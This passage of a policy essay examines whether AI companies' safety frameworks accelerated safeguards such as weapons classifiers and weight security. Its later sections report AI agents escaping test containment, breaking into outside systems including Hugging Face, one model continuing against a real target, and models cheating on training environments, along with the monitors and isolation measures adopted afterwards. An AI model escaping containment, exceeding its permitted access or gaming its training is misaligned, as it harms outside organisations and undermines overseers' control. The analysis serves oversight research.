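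Meta published the strict framework within weeks of the first model it applied to, so it could easily have fit the policy to the protections, or the protections to the policy, while working on both. Meta had also begun keeping its best model on its own servers, where a filter can work, after previously giving models away to people who could remove the filter. Either the framework or the move to its own servers could explain why serious weapons safeguards appeared when they did.

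According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the outside panel behind the Future of Life Institute's index said that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Meta still rose from sixth to fourth place in the index. If the panel is right, Meta improved its protections while weakening the threat of a pause that was supposed to force those improvements. This fits Karnofsky's view that the threat mattered less than a clear goal, but it fits equally well with the view that the protections had other causes.

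### Mistral and DeepSeek

Mistral joined the Seoul pledge in May 2024 but was not among the companies that Wildeford listed as publishing frameworks around the Paris summit. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was not one of the sixteen companies at Seoul. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* gives overall scores in July 2026 of 0.33 for Mistral, 0.47 for DeepSeek, 0.65 for xAI and 2.66 for Anthropic. Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI each received an F.

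These grades are weaker evidence than they look. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI, and safety frameworks are one of the categories it grades. A company without a framework will do badly for that reason alone, so the index cannot show independently that companies without frameworks have worse safeguards. The reviewers also rely on public data and information from the companies, so they may miss protections at a secretive company. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) placed DeepSeek in the bottom half for disclosure and gave Mistral no points for basic information about its models. OpenAI also scored nothing on basic model information, though it has published a great deal about its safeguards.

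Meta's refusal tests avoid this problem because they measure what a model does. DeepSeek-R1 refused 13 percent of the harmful biology prompts, and Kimi K2.5, from another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, refused 21 percent. On Meta's own chemical weapons questions, they refused 66 and 87 percent. So both companies had trained their models to turn down many chemical weapons requests but had done much less about biology. Meta doesn't say whether it used the companies' own services, which might run extra filters, but a serious attacker could avoid those filters by downloading the models.

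Having a policy did not guarantee strictness either. On 63 virology questions that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, Meta's assistant refused 87 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 48 percent, GPT-5.4 refused 9 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 2 percent. Both Chinese models refused none. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies let the companies decide what to block. OpenAI allows general scientific explanation and relies partly on tracking suspicious accounts, which this test would not detect.

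| Developer | Date and strength of commitment | First weapons-misuse classifier | Stated security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023; no launch, and in some cases no training, without specified protections, until February 2026 | May 2025 for biological weapons, with a general misuse classifier by 2023 | Most attackers without state backing, except insiders with access to weights |
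| OpenAI | December 2023; no launch above a risk limit, with the company judging whether safeguards are sufficient | April 2025, on models below the threshold | A list of practices, with no named attackers |
| Google DeepMind | 2024; protections at first chosen case by case | In use by late 2025, with few details | Chosen case by case in 2024 |
| xAI | February 2025 draft; a numerical limit on restricted answers from August 2025, gone by June 2026 | July 2025, days after the launch of Grok 4 | "A motivated non-state actor" in August 2025 |
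| Meta | February 2025; a stricter version in April 2026 | Optional for developers by 2024; in its own assistant by April 2026 | A list of practices, with no named attackers |
| Mistral | Seoul pledge of May 2024 | Unclear | Unclear; publishes some weights |
| DeepSeek | Did not join the Seoul pledge | Unclear | Publishes the weights of its main models |

In general, the companies that made commitments first were also the first to put dedicated weapons filters on their own products. But they also built the most capable models first, and no company needed a strong filter on a model with little knowledge of weapons.

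### Safeguards that no threshold required

Comparing safeguards within one company holds some of these differences constant. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) lists biological weapons, chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material as the subjects the company's filters cover. No capability threshold covered the last two, but xAI had other reasons to filter them. Child sexual abuse material is illegal almost everywhere, and a chatbot that encourages suicide brings lawsuits and bad publicity.

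Once a company runs a filter for these subjects, adding another subject takes fairly little work. This suggests some kind of weapons filter would have come anyway, perhaps as one more category in a general system, as it did in Llama Guard. The commitment probably had more effect on how hard the filter was to beat. Anthropic's policy called for experts to attack its safeguards at length, and they spent thousands of hours attacking its classifiers before the launch. xAI has reported no comparable test.

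For fraud and hacking, xAI relied on training and instructing the model to refuse. Its framework covered cyberattacks, but in August 2025 the company judged refusals sufficient because its models were still worse at hacking than human professionals. A risk could therefore be included in a framework without getting its own filter. Meta is a less useful comparison because its framework treats large-scale scams as a possible catastrophe.

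Prompt injection is a better test because none of the capability thresholds at Anthropic or Meta concern it. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in something a model reads, such as an email or a web page, to take control of the model. On a standard benchmark, Meta found that a single attempt succeeded 11.7 percent of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2 percent for GPT-5.4 and 0.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

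Anthropic's results suggest that a company can build a very good safeguard without a commitment when its customers need one. Anthropic did best on prompt injection, a risk its policy did not cover. The simplest explanation is that businesses let Claude act on their email and code, and would stop if strangers could hijack it. Meta's results on their own look like evidence for commitments, since its assistant led on biology, where a threshold applied, and its model trailed on prompt injection, where none did. But Meta's assistant was not yet connected to outside tools in this way, so its customers had less to lose from a hijacking.

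xAI's record on the same test got worse. It reported a success rate of 2 percent for attacks on Grok 4 in August 2025 and 33 percent for Grok 4.20 in April 2026. The earlier figure included protective instructions to the model, and the two tests may have differed in other ways. If the decline is real, a safeguard that nobody had promised became weaker while the weapons filter remained in place. But in the same months xAI was also preparing for laws that cover weapons and not prompt injection.

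These cases suggest that a promise adds least where laws, lawsuits or customers already press companies to build the same protection. In 2024, all three put only weak pressure on companies to protect against weapons misuse. The harm is rare, falls mostly on people who are not customers, and might never be traced to a particular model.

### Why careful companies confuse the comparison

The companies that made the strictest promises were probably already the most worried, which can make a policy look more effective than it was. Suppose that without a policy, a careful company would take 12 months to have a filter ready and a careless one would take 20, and that a policy would save either of them two months. If only the careful company adopts a policy, its filter is ready after 10 months and the other company's after 20. Crediting the policy with the whole ten-month gap would overstate its effect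 fivefold.

Copying distorts the comparison in the opposite direction. If the careless company borrows the careful one's published method and finishes in 11 months, the gap is only one month. The policy would then appear to have had almost no effect, even if it was the reason the method existed.

There is some direct evidence that, regardless of policy, xAI and Meta had concerned people who understood the danger well enough to measure it. Hendrycks, the xAI adviser, helped write the virology test that xAI used to measure Grok 4, according to xAI's own reference list. Summer Yue, the contact named on Meta's safety report, helped create a widely used test of weapons knowledge in 2024, before Meta had a framework.

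xAI had an adviser who knew the subject and a draft policy that mentioned filters, but it still launched Grok 4 without an effective filter. An outside adviser may have had little say over the launch, and staff at a more cautious company might have had more. If Karnofsky's account is right, staff concern at Anthropic is hard to treat as a separate explanation for the safeguards, because it took effect partly through the policy.

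## Did the commitments take effort from other protections?

Even if Anthropic's policy brought its weapons classifiers and weight security forward, the company may have delayed other protections to do so. Few people know how to secure an AI company or harden a model against jailbreaks, and a promise to finish one safeguard before the next launch largely determines what they work on. If a commitment only moves them from one safeguard to another, the public may be no safer.

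Suppose a company has ten security engineers and two projects, a promised barrier against weight theft and a long list of ordinary repairs. Each project takes 60 engineer-months. With five engineers on each, the company finishes both after twelve months. If the promise leads it to put all ten on the barrier first, the barrier is ready after six months and the repairs are still complete after twelve. But each repair is useful as soon as it is made, and after six months the company has made none, whereas it would have made half of them if it had split its staff. If another promise then falls due, the repairs wait again.

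If the company instead hired five more engineers, it could put ten on the barrier and keep five on the repairs, and the barrier would arrive six months early without delaying anything else. Whether the commitments brought protection forward overall therefore depends on how much of the effort behind them was new.

### Weight theft and ordinary security

While defending Anthropic's new policy in 2026, Karnofsky worried that the drive towards ASL-3 might have led the company to neglect the "unsexy" side of security, the many small fixes that help against many kinds of attacker. He said that staff who care about safety often do much of the work that a policy creates, so a badly chosen promise takes time from the people most likely to know of something better to do. If they think a requirement is unreasonable, they may meet its letter and ignore its purpose.

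Anthropic took a similar view in its Roadmap, writing that security is "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link". An attacker picks the easiest way in, so a company gains little by strengthening one defence far beyond the others. This objection is weaker for the outbound data limits, because a thief has to get the weights out however he got in. But the limits do little against someone who wants customer records, which take up far less space, or who only wants to use a model without permission.

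In the spring of 2026, when Anthropic was restricting Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, a worker at one of its contractors used his or her access to get into the model's protected environment and then let colleagues in, Tom's Hardware reported. Better control of contractors' accounts might have prevented this, but a barrier against copying the weights would not have. The incident doesn't show that work on the barrier caused the lapse, since contractors also cause breaches at companies that have never made a safety commitment.

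### A few topics or many

Karnofsky left open whether the classifiers' high robustness on a few topics was worth more than moderate robustness on many.

Whether it is better to concentrate effort on one topic depends on how the harm is spread across topics and who causes it. Suppose that, for the same effort, a company could cut the harm from one topic by 95 percent or the harm from every topic by 50 percent. Concentrating is better only if that topic accounts for more than 0.50 / 0.95, or about 53 percent, of the expected harm. But moderate protection tends to fail against people who keep trying. If their persistence means the broad protection cuts harm by only 20 percent, the threshold falls to about 21 percent.

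Weapons of mass destruction are a good candidate for concentrated effort, because the few people who would want help with them are likely to be persistent and the harm could be enormous. Hacking is a less clear case. It is common and becoming more dangerous as models improve, and the classifiers of 2025 did not cover it. Anthropic might have been better prepared for Mythos Preview if it had spread its effort more widely, but nobody has published figures that would settle this.

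### New staff and skills that carry over

If Karnofsky and Painter are right that the commitments led companies to hire more security staff, some of the effort was new. Neither said how many of those people the companies would have hired anyway for ordinary security.

The skills also seem to have carried over, as Karnofsky expected. Anthropic has since built several safeguards that resemble the weapons classifiers. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now runs classifiers on the inputs and outputs of its publicly released models to block malware development and the writing of attack code. It is reasonable to infer that the weapons work made these easier to build, because by then the company knew how to train such classifiers, run them efficiently and deal with false alarms. Its computing clusters now also block all outbound traffic by default,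 which is similar to the limits it introduced for ASL-3.

### Anthropic's security drive in the spring of 2026

That default block came out of a company-wide security effort Anthropic began in early April 2026, about six weeks after it dropped its promise to delay. The security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and employees were running autonomous agents at a scale the company's access controls were not built for.

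Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The company cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, retired old systems, and made its internal services verify one another before they communicated.

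Anthropic moved engineers from products and researchers from training, so the effort came from its business and not from other protections. This counts against the idea that safeguards compete for a fixed pool of people. No capability threshold required the move. The Roadmap's existing goal of improving security across the board may have helped, but Anthropic cited Mythos and its agents when explaining the decision.

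Even with 150 more people, Anthropic had to choose between safeguards. In May it postponed its project on research under extreme security to speed up the general improvements, and it expected the change to bring larger safety benefits. This is the clearest documented trade-off between two protections in Anthropic's record. Product engineers can fix permissions and retire old systems, but few can design an isolated research network, so specialists remain scarce even when general staff are plentiful. The change also moved effort in the direction Karnofsky wanted, from an exotic defence towards ordinary ones. A firm commitment to the exotic defence would have made the change harder.

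Weapons safeguards had not crowded out work on training environments, the simulated tasks Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning. In the month the security drive began, the company also stopped all changes to these environments for roughly a month. Staff had been producing new tasks faster than they could check them, and models were learning to cheat on some. Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. It later trained a model on 80 environments with known flaws. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, which Anthropic's public models did not do to the same degree. The experiment is good evidence that flawed environments are dangerous, but weaker evidence that the cleanup kept the public models better behaved.

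The spring effort still had a large gap. "What this work missed was evaluations," Anthropic wrote in August, "and third-party evaluations above all."

### What was missing in July

Companies test how well their models can hack by giving them hacking problems, usually with the normal safeguards reduced so that the results show the models' full ability. The test environment alone then has to contain the model.

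In July, OpenAI's agents escaped containment. The company had meant to keep them offline and apart from one another, but they exploited unknown flaws in a shared internal service, reached the internet and began to cooperate. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for solutions to their test problems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company already had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many of its training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. It had also left off the instructions and controls that surround its products, which in a later test could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

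One OpenAI team noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. The leaders who responded to an outage on 4 July did not understand what those messages meant, and the evaluations resumed after repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several such signs. There is little outside evidence on this. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The account of May and June is mostly OpenAI's own, though it checked its understanding with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike.

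OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs, the earliest in April. Irregular, an outside testing firm, ran the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access when they did, and the models generally assumed that the systems they found were part of the exercise. One older model continued after recognising that its target was real. Fortune (2026) attributed the faulty configuration to Irregular, while Anthropic called it a misunderstanding between the two companies and said it would handle the repairs as if it were responsible.

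Anthropic's models had used internet access that was left open, whereas OpenAI's had found a way out of a closed environment. Neither company had a second layer of protection behind the first. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular had properly checked every path to the internet before the tests, and nobody was watching these runs as they happened. Anthropic generally reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the intrusions either.

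### Whether the policies required containment

Anthropic's policy did not cover the containment of models under test. The closest provision is the threshold for sabotage by misaligned models in the version in force from 8 July. It applies to models that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Once models reach it, Anthropic plans to describe their abilities, their tendencies and its monitoring in its Risk Reports. Breaking into three companies during an exercise falls far short of this threshold. The earlier ASL-3 security standard dealt with people who might get in and steal weights, and had little to do with models getting out. In May 2026 the Roadmap's security and monitoring goals covered weights, model training and records of internal development, but did not list the containment of models under test.

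OpenAI's framework came closer, since it requires safeguards against a model's own harmful behaviour before large-scale internal use if the model is rated High in cybersecurity. The stricter rules for Critical models did not yet apply in July. OpenAI could argue that a test is not large-scale internal use, even if it involves many agents working for days. Either the rule did not cover the evaluation, which left a gap in the policy where a powerful model was least restricted, or it did, and OpenAI still did not switch on a monitor it already had.

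The gaps were therefore in areas that neither policy clearly covered, but that does not show that the commitments caused them. If the companies had lacked the engineers to contain their tests, the missing controls would probably have been unfamiliar or hard to build, but most were neither. OpenAI had monitors, and Anthropic was already blocking outbound traffic on its own clusters. Anthropic suggested a simpler reason, that a test range containing only fictional targets can look low-risk. The problem seems to have been inattention more than a shortage of staff. A policy may have contributed by focusing staff on particular dangers, but no published document supports that explanation.

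### What the companies built afterwards

Some of the steps that reporters described as responses to the incidents had started earlier. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the 150 engineers as one such response, but Anthropic says most of the teams had met their security criteria before the July disclosures.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Reason the company gave |
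|---|---|---|
| Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Spring | Exposure growing faster than defences |
| Anthropic stops all its cyber evaluations | 23 July | Signs that models had reached the internet |
| Anthropic installs a classifier that halts attempts to escape a test | By 31 August | The July disclosures |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks in August | The Hugging Face incident and, separately, Astra's abilities |
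| OpenAI requires monitors on tool-using training and tests of its stronger models | By 26 August | The same two reasons |
| OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access | By 18 November | The Hugging Face incident |

Anthropic's new classifier blocks any action it flags, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents, and asked outside testers to accept new rules. Under these rules, testers would keep cyber tests offline by default, have the model try to escape under supervision before the test begins, tell it exactly which systems are off limits, and watch each run live.

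OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and isolated its research systems more strictly. The extra monitoring uses about 20 percent more computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). By the end of October, the company was monitoring all its frontier reinforcement learning and evaluations. When OpenAI replayed the July activity, the monitoring system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay probably overstates how well the system would have worked in July, because OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors.

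A second escape was a fairer test of the monitors. In September, two months after the Hugging Face incident, a configuration error let a model in training reach the live internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This time, OpenAI knew while the run was still going. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company no longer relies on isolation alone.

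### Incidents against thresholds

Incidents moved the companies faster than the commitments did. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on the day it began its review and restarted them under new controls less than six weeks later, while its weapons classifiers took at least a year from the first published plan to launch. But this comparison favours the incidents, because much of the summer's work extended tools the companies already had, while the classifier team had to solve a research problem. The incidents also led to protections only after four organisations had suffered break-ins. Thresholds are meant to bring in protections before harm occurs, and the weapons classifiers did arrive before any known disaster involving Claude.

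Minor incidents did not have the same effect. OpenAI staff saw agents misbehaving in late May, and the outage in early July led to repairs but not to monitoring of the evaluations. Anthropic found its April breach only when it looked for one after another company's embarrassment. The incident that moved resources was a serious breach, which its outside victim disclosed five days before OpenAI admitted its part. A company that relies on incidents to direct its safety work may have to wait for one it cannot keep secret.

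OpenAI's response can't be cleanly divided between the July breach and Astra's approach to the Critical level. The company was dealing with both in the same weeks and says it strengthened its safeguards because of both. It is also rewriting its framework, which Constantin's headline links to the breach and the article's summary links to Astra. The monitoring rules allow a rough division. They cover training and tests for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the kind of work in which the breach happened. For Astra and models like it, they also cover all other use with tools, and OpenAI links this wider rule to the models' possible Critical abilities. The breach probably explains most of the first requirement, and the Critical threshold most of the second.

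Two companies in one summer are too few to establish which cause is generally stronger, especially since Anthropic was partly responding to what had happened at OpenAI. Neither company had a clear rule on containing models under test, so it is unclear from these cases whether such a rule would have got the monitors switched on in time.
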